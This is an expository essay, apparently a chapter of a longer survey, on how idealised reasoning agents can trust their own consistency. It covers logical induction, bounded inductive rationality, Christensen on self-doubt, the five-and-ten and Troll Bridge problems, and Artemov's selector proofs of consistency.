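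Garrabrant and colleagues admit that this alone is unimpressive, because an agent that trusted every theory until someone refuted it would do as well. A logical inductor also learns to recognise inconsistent theories early. Given an efficiently generated list of inconsistent theories, the probability it assigns on day n to "the n-th theory is inconsistent" approaches 1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are very long. It can also learn to trust theories stronger than its own. If its theory is PA and ZFC is consistent, it comes to trust that ZFC produces no contradiction within f(n) symbols.

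The price of the sentence asserting T's full consistency behaves differently, because the limiting price of any sentence that T neither proves nor refutes is strictly between 0 and 1. The proof uses a trader that starts with 1 dollar. It spends up to 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 1/2, up to 25 cents on another when the price falls below 1/4, and so on. If the price went to 0, the trader would buy infinitely many shares for a total of at most 1 dollar. Since T never refutes the sentence, each share might still be worth 1 dollar, so the possible value of the trader's holdings would grow without limit. A similar trader keeps the price from going to 1.

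A sound theory neither proves nor refutes its own consistency, so the theorem applies to Con. The result can be stranger for a theory that is consistent but unsound, as the last row shows.

| Theory | Limiting price of "no contradiction within n symbols", for each n | Limiting price of "T is consistent" |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | Undefined, because no possible truth values remain | Undefined |
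| Sound | 1 | Strictly between 0 and 1 |
| PA + ¬Con(PA), if PA is consistent | 1 | 0 |

A logical inductor with the theory in the last row becomes certain that there is a contradiction, because its theory proves this. For any given length, it also becomes certain that the proof of the contradiction is longer than that.

An agent with a sound theory has a milder version of the same attitude. Suppose its probability for Con settles at 0.9. The agent has ruled out a proof of a contradiction of each particular length, so the remaining 0.1 belongs to a proof longer than any length one can name. No ordinary number could code such a proof, but T can't rule out *non-standard numbers*, which would come after all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. One of these might satisfy the formula "x codes a proof of a contradiction".

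With infinitely many bets, a bookmaker could exploit these limiting prices. The agent buys a ticket on inconsistency for 0.1. For every n, it also sells a ticket on "the shortest contradiction has exactly n symbols" for 0, its limiting price. If there is no contradiction, the agent loses 0.1. If the shortest contradiction has 5,000 symbols, the agent collects 1 on the first ticket, pays out 1 on the ticket for 5,000, and still loses 0.1. Finitely many tickets don't guarantee a loss. If the bookmaker buys only the tickets up to a million symbols, a shortest contradiction of a million and one symbols leaves the agent 0.9 ahead. So the agent's prices guarantee a loss only if the bookmaker can make infinitely many bets at once.

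The argument that keeps the price of Con above 0 also depends on how one counts profits. If T is consistent, the trader that buys up cheap shares in Con never receives any payment for them. It counts as exploiting the prices only because each unsettled share might still be worth 1. An agent interested only in actual payments could let the price go to 0. Logical induction therefore gives meaning to the price of a share that never settles by stipulating that the share keeps its possible value forever.

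The theorems also don't determine where between 0 and 1 the price of Con should settle. A general bound keeps the prices of sentences with shorter descriptions further from 0 and 1, but it contains an unspecified constant, so it can't be used to decide whether to be 60% or 99.9% confident in PA.

### What the agent believes about its own prices

A logical inductor can also price sentences about its own prices. If its price for a sentence on day n lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and not too close to either, then its price on the same day for "my price for this sentence is between 0.4 and 0.6" approaches 1 as n grows. As in the 2013 result, this self-knowledge becomes arbitrarily precise but never exact, though here the agent can compute the prices.

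The sentence W now becomes a series of sentences, one for each day n, saying "on day n, my price for this sentence is below 0.3". The agent's prices for these sentences converge to 0.3. Garrabrant and colleagues explain why by imagining a friend with a precise brain scanner, who asks how likely it is that at 10 o'clock tomorrow you will assign this very claim a probability below 80%. Becoming confident that the claim is true makes it false, and becoming confident that it is false makes it true. Your confidence ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell which side of 80% the scanner will show.

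Self-trust is the agent's trust in its later prices. One theorem states that its price for a sentence today is approximately the price it expects to have on a given later day. The agent therefore doesn't expect its later prices to be too high or too low on average, but it may still trust them very little. Suppose an agent gives a sentence A a price of 0.5 today, and is certain that its later self will work out whether A is true and then believe the opposite. The later price will be 0 if A is true and 1 if it is false, so the expected later price is still 0.5.

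By a better definition, an agent trusts itself if, on learning that its later price for A will be above 0.9, it would now price A at 0.9 or more. This is a probabilistic version of □A → A, with high confidence in place of proof. It can't hold for every sentence. For example, let L be equivalent to "my later price for L will be below 0.9". If the agent learns that its later price for L will be above 0.9, it knows that L is false and should price it at 0.

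Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this case by blurring the threshold. Let p be the threshold and δ a small width. A later price of p or less gets weight 0, a later price of p + δ or more gets weight 1, and the weight rises in a straight line in between. With p = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, a later price of 0.905 gets weight 0.5. The theorem then states that, in the limit,

expected value of (weight × truth value of A) ≥ p × expected value of the weight.

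If the weight were always 0 or 1, this would be the definition just given. The blurring prevents the agent from using exact information about its later price to outguess its later self about sentences such as L.

This answers much of Christiano's question. A reasoner with probabilities can trust its later conclusions without coming to believe everything. But the guarantees hold only in the limit. A logical inductor with all its prices on day 23 set to 0 is still a logical inductor, because the definition allows any finite number of days with bad prices. Garrabrant and colleagues also acknowledge that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and doesn't make decisions.

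### Testing promises instead of assigning probabilities

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, study an agent that does make decisions. It faces an endless series of choices, each time picks an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a collection of hypotheses, which are efficient programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

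- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if, on those tests, the rewards fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

The *adversarial offer* shows how these conditions work together. Option *a* always pays 0.5. Option *b* pays 1 if the agent's program chooses *a*, and 0 if it chooses *b*. An agent that knew every logical truth would know its own choice in advance. If that choice were *a*, the agent would see that *b* pays 1 and choose *b* instead. If it were *b*, the agent would see that *b* pays 0 and choose *a*. Its choice would contradict what it knew in both cases, so no such agent can exist.

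A bounded agent can learn to choose *a*. One hypothesis recommends *a* every time and predicts a reward of 0.5. Choosing *a* always gives at least that much, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and from some point on the agent's estimate must be at least 0.5. The first condition then requires its average reward to be at least 0.5. Since *b* gives a reward of 0 whenever the agent chooses it, the agent has to choose *a* nearly all the time.

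The same reasoning protects the agent from sure losses in the long run. If one option always guarantees at least a certain amount, and the agent can easily identify that option, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least that amount. A bookmaker who offers bad bets every day may win some of them, but can't keep taking money from an agent that can decline them.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by holding an auction among the hypotheses. The hypothesis with the highest bid decides what the agent does, pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money and can no longer outbid the others, but every hypothesis receives a small allowance so that the agent never stops testing it completely. The auction needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses do, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that,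 apart from trivial cases, no such agent can use only as much time as its hypotheses.

This theory applies easily to finite consistency. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a guaranteed reward of 0.6 and a ticket on "no contradiction within n symbols", with n growing and each ticket settled immediately. If its theory is consistent, the agent learns to take the ticket. A ticket on full consistency doesn't fit the setup, because every choice has to produce a reward. If an unsettled ticket counts as a reward of 0, the agent learns to prefer any guaranteed payment, however small. This preference results from how the reward is counted and doesn't reflect doubt about its own consistency.

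### Should an ideal agent doubt its own reasoning?

All these agents have limited computing power. In *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?* (2007), the philosopher David Christensen asks whether self-doubt would remain without that limitation. He starts with a person who has proved a theorem of logic and checked the proof several times. A trusted colleague then reports that someone has been putting a drug in people's coffee. The drug makes 99% of those who drink it prone to errors in reasoning, and most of them notice only sweaty palms. The person has drunk the coffee and has sweaty palms.

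Let A be the theorem, and let M be "in believing A, I have come to believe something false through a mistake in reasoning". The report makes M quite likely. Since M implies that A is false, the person can't be certain of A while taking M seriously. But the rules of probability require certainty about every truth of logic. Christensen thinks the person would be irrational to follow those rules here, even if they belong to the lucky 1% and the proof is flawless.

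Christensen argues that even an ideal agent that never makes mistakes may have reason to doubt itself, because being perfect is different from knowing that one is perfect. A spotless record doesn't rule out a mistake tomorrow, and an agent that feels clear-headed could have taken a drug that impairs reasoning without changing how clear-headed people feel. Nor can the agent build up confidence by counting its own successes. If it accepts 10,000 theorems and concludes that it has been right 10,000 times in a row, it is like a driver who checks a fuel gauge against the gauge's own reading.

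Christensen concludes that three ideals conflict for an agent with limited information:

- Its beliefs should obey the rules of probability.
- Its beliefs about factual matters, including its own reliability, should fit its evidence.
- Its confidence in a conclusion should reflect how reliable it thinks the reasoning behind that conclusion is.

An agent with no beliefs about itself would avoid the conflict, but Christensen doubts it would be ideal. He compares it to someone who is certain it is four o'clock because they have never considered that their watch might be wrong.

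A logical inductor does well on the first ideal in the limit but badly on the third. Suppose its price for Con settles at 0.9, and T proves that the lower gate is shut. Its price for "the lower gate is shut" still goes to 1, as it does for every theorem, and so does its price for that sentence conditional on T being inconsistent. Its doubt about T affects its prices for sentences that T leaves open, but not its confidence in anything T proves. An agent at the lock that used these prices would eventually open the upper gate just as if it had no doubt about T.

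Jordan Howard Sobel, another philosopher, defended self-confidence with a sure-loss argument. An agent whose prices break the rules of probability is open to an ordinary Dutch book. An agent whose prices obey the rules, but who isn't certain of this, will accept a bet that loses money if the prices obey the rules and pays if they break them, so it will lose. Christensen replies that logic alone doesn't guarantee this loss, because to win the bookmaker must also know that the agent's prices obey the rules.

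This reply needs some adjustment when the bet is on consistency. Whether an agent's prices obey the rules is a contingent fact, but if T is consistent, its consistency is a necessary truth of arithmetic. An agent that pays 0.02 for a ticket on its own inconsistency then loses 0.02 however things turn out. But T doesn't prove that the agent will lose, so the bookmaker still has to know something that doesn't follow from the agent's theory. The agent is like someone who hasn't computed a digit of π. It loses because it knows less than the bookmaker, which doesn't show that its prices are incoherent.

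### Correcting confidence with a track record

The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush has defended a rule for how an agent can use evidence about its own reliability to correct its confidence. Under this rule, an agent that learns that the statements it believes to degree x are true with probability y should change its confidence in them from x to y.

Suppose the reasoner at the lock gives "the lower gate is shut" a probability of 0.995. Opening the upper gate then has an expected value of 0.995 × 1 − 0.005 × 100 = 0.495, so it should open the gate. But it finds in its records that only 950 of 1,000 earlier statements with this probability were true. With the corrected probability of 0.95, the expected value is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05, so it should keep the upper gate shut. What the reasoner has learned about arguments of this kind changes its decision, even though it has found no mistake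 in its argument about the lower gate.

If the reasoner corrects each price separately, however, the corrected prices may be inconsistent with one another. Suppose exactly one of three valves is stuck, and the reasoner prices the three possibilities at 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. In its records, statements priced at 0.90 are true 80% of the time, and those priced at 0.05 are true 8% of the time. The corrected prices are 0.80, 0.08 and 0.08, which add up to 0.96. A bookmaker can buy all three tickets from the reasoner for 0.96 and collect 1 on the ticket for the stuck valve. The reasoner therefore has to correct the three prices together, and its record for each price isn't enough to determine how. Christensen's first and third ideals conflict here too, although none of the statements is a truth of logic.

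It is hard for an agent to get a track record on questions of consistency. Suppose an agent assigned probability 0.99 to the consistency of each of 100 theories and has since found contradictions in three of them. Its bets on the other 97 are still unsettled. The agent knows only that at most 97 of the 100 theories are consistent, so it may have reason to lower its probabilities but never to raise them. If it had instead bet on whether each theory has a proof of a contradiction at most a million symbols long, it could in principle settle all 100 bets and find out how often it was right.

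## 2010 to 2021: decisions whose outcome depends on the agent's own consistency

An agent that assigns probability 0.98 to its own consistency should accept a bet that gains 10 if it is consistent and loses 10 if it isn't. In a decision problem called Troll Bridge, some agents refuse this bet whatever probability they assign to their consistency. They refuse because of how they work out what would happen if they accepted. Since about 2010, decision theorists have discussed a simpler form of this difficulty, a problem with two banknotes.

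### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, but not both. It knows the payoffs and its own program, and it chooses by proof. It goes through a list of sentences, each of which gives one payoff for taking the 5 and one for taking the 10. As soon as it proves one of these sentences, it takes the note with the higher payoff. Suppose the list starts with this sentence:

S: If I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0.

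The second half looks false. But in classical logic a conditional is true whenever its condition is false, so S is true if the agent takes the 5. The agent can therefore reason as follows:

1. Suppose I can prove S.
2. Then I take the 5, because S gives it the higher payoff.
3. I get 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. I don't take the 10, so the second half is true as well.
5. So if I can prove S, then S is true.
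6. S, by Löb's theorem.

The agent has now proved S, so it takes the 5. Everything it has proved is true, and its theory may be sound. But S is useless as a guide to the choice, since its second half is true only because the agent takes the 5. Decision theorists call such proofs *spurious*.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the obstacles facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, and contrasts these agents with those in traditional models. A traditional agent acts on its environment from outside, and a function gives the outcome of every action, so the outcome of taking the 10 is 10 even if the agent never takes it. The agent with the banknotes has only a theory of a world that contains its own program, and in that world it takes only one note.

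### A car that proves its way onto the slow road

Alex Flint's *Agency and the unreliable autonomous car* describes a similar case in which a car chooses between two routes. The car lists sentences that give an arrival time for each route, shuffles the list, and searches for a proof of up to a million characters for each sentence in turn. It then acts on what it finds.

Suppose route 1 takes one hour and route 2 takes three, and the shuffle puts this sentence first: "If I take route 1, I arrive after five hours, and if I take route 2, I arrive after three." If the car proved this sentence, it would take route 2 and arrive after three hours, so the sentence would be true. By Löb's theorem, the car can therefore prove it, and it takes the slow route. The same argument would fail if the sentence gave two hours for route 2, because the car would still arrive after three.

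One commenter answered that the builders can't really have been trying to make a car pick a route. Flint replied that the method seems very compelling because it amounts to proving what each action leads to and choosing the best one.

In Flint's first version, the car looked for a proof that a sentence was consistent with its model of the world, instead of a proof of the sentence itself. A commenter pointed out that, by the second incompleteness theorem, a car with a consistent model would never find such a proof, so it would go through its whole list without choosing a route. If its model were inconsistent, it might find one, but then it could easily take the wrong road. Flint agreed and changed the algorithm to search for a proof of the sentence itself.

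The same commenter objected that Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length, while the car stops searching at a million characters. Flint conceded that the limited case is more delicate, and pointed to Andrew Critch's version of the theorem for bounded proofs. So whether the car makes its mistake depends on the limit and on how it searches. The limit must be high enough for the car to find the self-confirming proof.

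### Doing whatever one proves one won't do

A common remedy is to program the agent to take an action immediately if it proves that it won't take that action. Researchers call this the chicken rule, though *contrary-action rule* is a plainer name.

The rule blocks the proof of S. The agent knows the payoffs, so it can prove "if I take the 10, I get 10". If it could also prove S, it could prove that it won't take the 10, because it can't get both 10 and 0. The rule would then make it take the 10, and S would be false. Step 5 of the argument no longer works.

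More generally, a consistent agent with this rule never proves that it won't take an action. If it proved this, it would take the action. It could then also prove that it takes the action, by following its own program, and the two proofs would contradict each other. So it can't dismiss an option on the grounds that it has proved it won't choose it.

The drawback is that the agent can't be certain of its own decisions. At the lock, the rule would read "if I prove that I will never open both gates at once, open both gates". A consistent reasoner never finds such a proof, so it never opens both gates on the strength of this rule. But an inconsistent reasoner can find one and may well flood the lock, so anyone who installs the rule is betting that the agent is consistent.

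### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge* presents a problem he credits to Sam Eisenstat. An agent that reasons in PA wants to cross a bridge. A troll will destroy the bridge if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", which in the first version means that PA is inconsistent.

| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent crosses | +10 | −10 |
| The agent stays back | 0 | 0 |

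Demski's agent considers every pair of an action and a payoff and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. This has much the same effect as the contrary-action rule, because a proof that the agent won't take an action also proves that the action would bring the highest payoff. Since staying back always gives 0, we can treat the agent as one that crosses if it can prove that crossing gives +10 and otherwise stays back.

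Let B be the sentence "if I cross, I get −10". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose I can prove B.
2. Suppose I cross.
3. I cross only after proving that crossing gives +10, so I can prove that as well.
4. I can't get both −10 and +10, so from steps 1 and 3 I can prove that I don't cross.
5. I can also prove that I cross, by checking the proof in step 3 and following my own program.
6. So I can prove a contradiction, and PA is inconsistent.
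7. The troll destroys the bridge, and I get −10.
8. So, given step 1, if I cross, I get −10. That is B.
9. So if I can prove B, then B is true.
10. B, by Löb's theorem.

Demski first supposes that the agent crosses, then applies Löb's theorem under that supposition. A commenter objected that this isn't valid in general, because the theorem requires a proof of □B → B that doesn't rest on extra suppositions. The agent has such a proof at step 9 if the suppositions are made in the order above.

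The agent now knows that crossing would bring −10. If PA is consistent, PA can't also prove that crossing brings +10, so the agent doesn't cross. Demski accepts that decision, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't establish that the bridge is safe. But he objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would fall, and thinks the agent should be unsure.

### Refusing at any odds

An agent that weighs risks might be expected to do better. If it gives a probability of 0.02 to the bridge falling, crossing is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 10 = 9.6. Demski's second agent uses probabilities and follows three rules, in this order:

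- If my probability for crossing is 0, cross.
- If my probability for staying back is 0, stay back.
- Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected payoff, and stay back if they are equal.

The troll now destroys the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule, the contrary-action rule stated in probabilities. The argument is almost the same as before. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing gives −10, and suppose it crosses. If it had assigned crossing a probability above 0, its expected payoff from crossing would have been −10 and it would not have crossed. So it crossed because of the first rule, and the troll destroys the bridge. Therefore, if the agent can prove that crossing gives −10, crossing does give −10. The agent can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing gives −10.

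The agent is certain of whatever it has proved, so its expected payoff from crossing is −10, no matter how confident it was in its own consistency beforehand. The size of the penalty makes no difference either. If the penalty for a fallen bridge were only 0.000001, the agent would still give up a likely gain of 10 to avoid it.

This version needs assumptions that the first one didn't. The agent must give probability 0 to everything its theory refutes, and its theory must be able to prove that it does so. The agent also stays back only if its probability for crossing is in fact above 0, since otherwise the first rule would make it cross. Its probability is above 0 if it gives probability 0 only to sentences its theory refutes, because a consistent agent with the first rule can't refute "I cross".

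No real agent can take account of every proof, but Demski argues that it only has to respect the proofs it finds and eventually find this one. A commenter replied that this changes the meaning of □. If □ means "provable in PA", an agent that hasn't yet found the proof may cross because crossing looks good, but if □ means "my search will find a proof", the ordinary form of Löb's theorem no longer applies. Demski answered that Critch's bounded version of the theorem can be used instead, but only with further assumptions, because a limited search isn't guaranteed to find the right proof. The argument therefore holds against unlimited agents, but for limited ones it depends on how they search.

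An agent made to cross at random now and then would learn that the bridge holds, unless the troll also punishes random exploration, which Demski counts as another dumb reason for crossing. In that case the argument applies again. He also claims that an agent built on logical induction could cross successfully for a long time, gaining 10 each time, and then find the proof and never cross again. *Troll Bridge* omits the proof of this claim.

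For an agent that learns only from rewards and doesn't reason about proofs, the outcome depends on its initial beliefs. A troll that punishes exploration can stop the agent from learning to cross, but an agent that starts out expecting crossing to be good crosses, gets its reward and keeps crossing. In Troll Bridge proper, no initial belief in its own consistency helps the agent.

### Is the refusal absurd?

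Demski compares the agent to people in the Smoking Lesion, a standard problem in decision theory. A lesion causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. *Evidential decision theory* rates an action by what you would expect if you learned you had taken it. It recommends against smoking, because smokers are more likely to have the lesion. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the action causes, so it permits smoking. The agent at the bridge similarly treats its own crossing as a symptom of inconsistency and doesn't cross, as if staying back could keep PA consistent.

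He also gives an example from chess. A player sees a way to force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. But the player reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, and so rejects a winning move without finding anything wrong with it.

One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was perfectly sane and restated it as follows. If the agent crosses, it has proved that crossing is a good idea, and has therefore proved that it is consistent. Only an inconsistent reasoner can do that, so the bridge would fall, and the agent should not cross. This argument is valid, and it uses the second incompleteness theorem in place of Löb's theorem. The converse also holds, because an inconsistent PA proves that crossing gives +10. The simplified agent therefore crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent, so it is right about what crossing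 would mean.

The same commenter denied that the agent believes it can control its sanity, arguing that an agent that jumps off a roof only after falsely proving that jumping is wise jumps because it is already mad. Another commenter thought the agent's conditional is right for somebody watching it from the riverbank, but wrong for the agent to use in making its decision.

In response, Demski conceded that it can be sensible to expect further mistakes after a move that looks foolish. He still thinks this is crazy if the move looks foolish *only* because of the mistakes expected to follow it. He allows that the proof-based agent may be sane by this standard, since it could never cross the bridge as a calculated risk, but he thinks the probabilistic agent is not. For the proof-based agent, he thinks the main question is whether it is unreasonable for an agent to think that its choice controls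 PA's consistency.

Comparing programs instead of beliefs removes part of the disagreement. Suppose a builder who assigns probability 0.98 to PA being consistent has to choose a program for the agent in the first version of the problem.

| Program | If PA is consistent | If PA is inconsistent | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross after proving that crossing gives +10 | 0 | −10 | −0.2 |
| Always cross | +10 | −10 | 9.6 |
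| Never cross | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program that requires proof never does better than the one that always crosses, and it does worse if PA is consistent. It also does worse than never crossing, because it crosses only when the bridge falls. The agent's conclusion is true, as its defenders say, but it is true because the agent runs a program that nobody should choose for this bridge.

The result also depends on what the agent does by default. A commenter noted that the proof fails if the agent crosses, instead of staying back, when it finds no useful proof. Demski replied that the troll can be changed so that it also destroys the bridge when the agent crosses by default. That restores the proof, but such a troll punishes an agent whose theory is consistent, which makes the problem look less like a fair test of the agent's reasoning.

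### Attempts at a better "what if"

Most proposed repairs look for a better account of *counterfactuals*, statements about what would happen if the agent did something it may not do. Scott Garrabrant informally conjectured that when a theory proves conflicting consequences of an action, the genuine consequence is the one with a much shorter proof. This works for the banknotes, where "if I take the 10, I get 10" follows directly from the payoffs, while proving the spurious alternative requires a longer argument about the agent's own program.

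Eisenstat devised the original form of the bridge problem to refute this idea. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a risky action that yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and a safe action that yields 5. If the agent searches only for proofs of up to n symbols, PA has a proof that the risky action doesn't yield 10, and its length grows only with the logarithm of n. Any proof that the action yields 10 must be longer than n symbols, or the agent would find it and act on it. Judged by proof length, the bad outcome is therefore the genuine consequence of the risky action.

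Eisenstat argues that the proof goes wrong by running causally backwards, from the agent's action to the success of the search that caused it. To work out what would happen if the agent crossed, one can take a causal model, cut the links between the action and its causes, and follow only its effects. Nobody had an equally good way to cut links between mathematical statements.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried a related measure based on the distance between statements, but an update to the post reports that Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too. *Counterfactual Induction* built proof length into a variant of logical induction. It gives definite answers about impossible worlds, but replaces probabilities with a more general kind of "valuation". The answers can still be bad, and the bridge problem was aimed at exactly this way of choosing them.

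Another suggestion is that the agent should stop thinking before it reaches the harmful proof. Demski replies that somebody must then specify when to stop. The proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, when its other beliefs are still unreliable. Letting the agent discard the proof and return to its earlier beliefs isn't a general solution either, because someone might punish it for failing to act on a fact it had discovered and then chosen to forget.

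### Counterfactuals learned from experience

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski proposed giving the agent two estimates for each action. One is the ordinary conditional expectation, which has to follow the agent's proofs. The other is a counterfactual expectation, which guides the agent's decisions and has to match the result whenever the agent takes the action. Demski argues that the two should agree in practice, and claims to have a Dutch book against any agent for which they differ. They may still differ inside a supposition.

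Suppose the agent's counterfactual expectation for crossing is +10, and it assumes that it can prove that crossing gives −10. Under that assumption it may still cross, because the proof doesn't change its counterfactual expectation. It would then be crossing for a good reason, and the bridge would stand. So the agent can no longer show that if "crossing gives −10" is provable, then it is true, and Löb's theorem doesn't yield a proof. Since the agent never finds the proof, its conditional expectation can be +10 as well.

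One can check the idea on the simplest program of this kind, which always crosses. For that program, the statement B, "crossing gives −10", is equivalent to "I am inconsistent", or □⊥. The crucial step from "I can prove B" to B then becomes □□⊥ → □⊥, which is true of a sound reasoner but can't be proved by it.

Demski considered a troll that punishes any difference between the two estimates. Such a troll would punish every agent that doesn't follow evidential decision theory, and agents that do follow it don't cross. No agent could get across, so failing to cross would no longer be evidence of bad reasoning.

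The harder question is how an agent could learn its counterfactuals. Demski tests this on Newcomb's problem. A small box contains $1, and a big box contains $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only the big box. An agent that takes only the big box gets $10. But if it believes that its choice can't affect the contents, it concludes that taking both boxes would have got it $11, when it would actually have got $1. Experience never corrects this belief, because it concerns an action the agent didn't take.

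Bets that are refunded when their condition fails might help, because the agent would then learn only from actions it took. In ordinary probability theory, though, a proof that crossing gives −10 makes a bet on "+10 if I cross" worthless, and the original argument applies again. Demski would need conditional bets whose value isn't changed by such proofs. He calls this a radical departure from the usual definition of conditional probability, and as of 2021 he had not constructed such bets.

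An agent forced to try every action would get more evidence, but it would eventually press any button that would destroy the world. Demski prefers an agent that experiments only when it expects the information to be worth the risk. Such an agent could learn that a bridge is safe without testing every button, but only if its first guess about the bridge isn't too pessimistic.

Later work has returned to agents that must trust their successors. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected payoff preserve their own properties over time. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent may not need a proof before it trusts a successor, but Troll Bridge shows that if it becomes certain of everything it proves, a Löbian proof about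 its own next action can still override its probabilities.

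## The debate up to 2026: can self-trust be justified without a proof?

An agent that opens lock gates, crosses bridges or builds successors has to rely on its own reasoning, and by the second incompleteness theorem it can't first prove that this reasoning is consistent. Anyone who thinks this reliance is justified, and not just a bet of the kind Marchal describes, has to change what counts as a proof, how much arithmetic the reasoner accepts, which laws its beliefs obey, or the demand for a proof itself.

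### Proofs the reasoner can inspect

The reflection principle □A → A covers every possible proof of A, including proofs that nobody has found yet. The logician Sergei Artemov avoids this generality with the *logic of proofs*, which he developed in the 1990s from an idea of Gödel's. It replaces the box with a name for a particular proof, so that t:A means "t is a proof of A". Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, notes that PA proves

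t:A → A

for every particular t and A. Gödel suggested this in 1938, and Artemov and Strassen proved it independently in 1992.

PA proves t:A → A for each specific t and A, because checking a given proof takes only a finite calculation. If t is a proof of A, then PA proves A, and therefore also t:A → A. If t isn't a proof of A, then PA proves that t:A is false, and therefore again proves t:A → A, since a conditional with a false condition is true.

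□A means "some x is a proof of A", so the principle □A → A amounts to "for every x, if x is a proof of A, then A". PA proves each instance of this. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent that, because it restricts only the general statement, which PA proves only if it proves A.

So the reasoner at the lock can justify relying on a finished proof once it has one. This is a modest gain, because a proof that the lower gate is shut already lets it conclude that the gate is shut. It still can't approve a rule for acting on proofs it hasn't yet seen.

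### Consistency, one proof at a time

Artemov accepts Gödel's theorem that PA can't prove the sentence Con(PA), but denies that this sentence is the right way to express PA's consistency. Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". Con(PA) is the single sentence "for every n, A(n)". Artemov instead represents consistency as the infinite sequence of sentences A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on.

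If PA is consistent, it proves every member of this series by calculation. Artemov asks for more than that, namely a *selector proof*, which has two parts:

- a mechanical procedure s that turns each number n into a PA proof of A(n);
- a single PA proof that s succeeds for every n.

*Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), an earlier paper by Artemov, explains why the procedure has to be explicit. Suppose PA proves only that for every n there is *some* proof of A(n). To conclude that these proofs really exist, one has to assume that PA proves no false statements of this kind. Anyone can run an explicit procedure and check the result.

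Artemov's procedure works as follows:

1. Take a number n that codes a derivation in PA, and find a limit k on the complexity of the formulas in it. Complexity here depends on how the quantifiers "for every" and "there is" alternate.
2. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski, PA can't define truth for all its sentences. But it can define truth for sentences of complexity up to k, so use that definition.
3. Prove that every axiom in the derivation is true in this sense, and that the rules of inference lead only from truths to truths. Every line of the derivation is then true.
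4. Prove that 0 = 1 isn't true in this sense. The derivation therefore doesn't end in 0 = 1, which is A(n).

PA can verify that these steps work for every n. The difference from a proof of Con is a matter of where "for every n" stands:

| Statement | Does PA prove it, if PA is consistent? |
|---|---|
| A(n), for each particular n | Yes |
| "For every n, I can prove A(n)" | Yes |
| "For every n, A(n)", which is Con(PA) | No |

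The reasoner would need uniform reflection, which PA doesn't prove, to get from the second row to the third. Weaver's machine had the same gap.

The gap also appears in the axioms the procedure uses. As the derivations become more complex, step 3 needs induction for more complex formulas, so no finite set of PA's axioms is enough for every n. Artemov calls a selector proof *compact* if a finite set is enough. For any given finite set of its axioms, PA can prove that the set's theorems are true, so a compact selector proof of consistency would lead to a proof of Con(PA). *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) concludes that Gödel's theorem rules out compact proofs of consistency but not others.

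### Is it a proof of consistency?

Artemov argues that Con(PA) is stronger than the claim that PA is consistent. PA's axioms don't exclude the possibility that a non-standard number, larger than all the ordinary ones, satisfies the formula for "x codes a proof of 0 = 1". No such number codes an actual proof, so Artemov considers it irrelevant to whether PA is consistent.

He presented this argument in a September 2025 talk to a Moscow seminar, *Representing and proving the consistency of PA in PA*. According to a written reply that accompanied the talk, the variables of arithmetic are meant to range over ordinary numbers. Read that way, Con(PA) means exactly that PA has no proof of a contradiction. This seems right. Non-standard numbers explain why PA can't prove Con(PA), but they explain equally well why PA can't prove any other true universal statement it leaves open, and they don't change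 what those statements mean.

The reply also objects that Artemov's proof concerns what PA can prove, and that inferring consistency from it requires trusting PA's proofs. Artemov answers with the principle t:A → A. For any particular n, PA can prove that s(n) is a proof of A(n) and then infer A(n) without further trust. But this only gives the result in the first row of the table, one number at a time.

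Artemov also defends selector proofs as ordinary mathematical practice. For example, to show that the product of two polynomials is always a polynomial, mathematicians take any two, calculate the coefficients of the product and prove that the resulting equation holds. He adds that selector proofs are safe because they don't let PA prove any new theorems.

Having a selector is not by itself evidence that a theory is consistent. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) describes a much simpler selector and traces the idea to Pavel Pudlák's work in the 1980s. This selector proves A(n) by calculation unless n codes a contradiction, in which case it derives A(n) from that contradiction. It works for any theory with a modest amount of arithmetic, even an inconsistent one.

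Artemov excludes such tricks by requiring a "contentual" proof, one that gives a genuine reason why n can't code a contradiction. Grobner shows how to meet this requirement for set theory and many other theories. The procedure finds the finitely many axioms that a derivation uses, then supplies the theory's own proof that those axioms are consistent.

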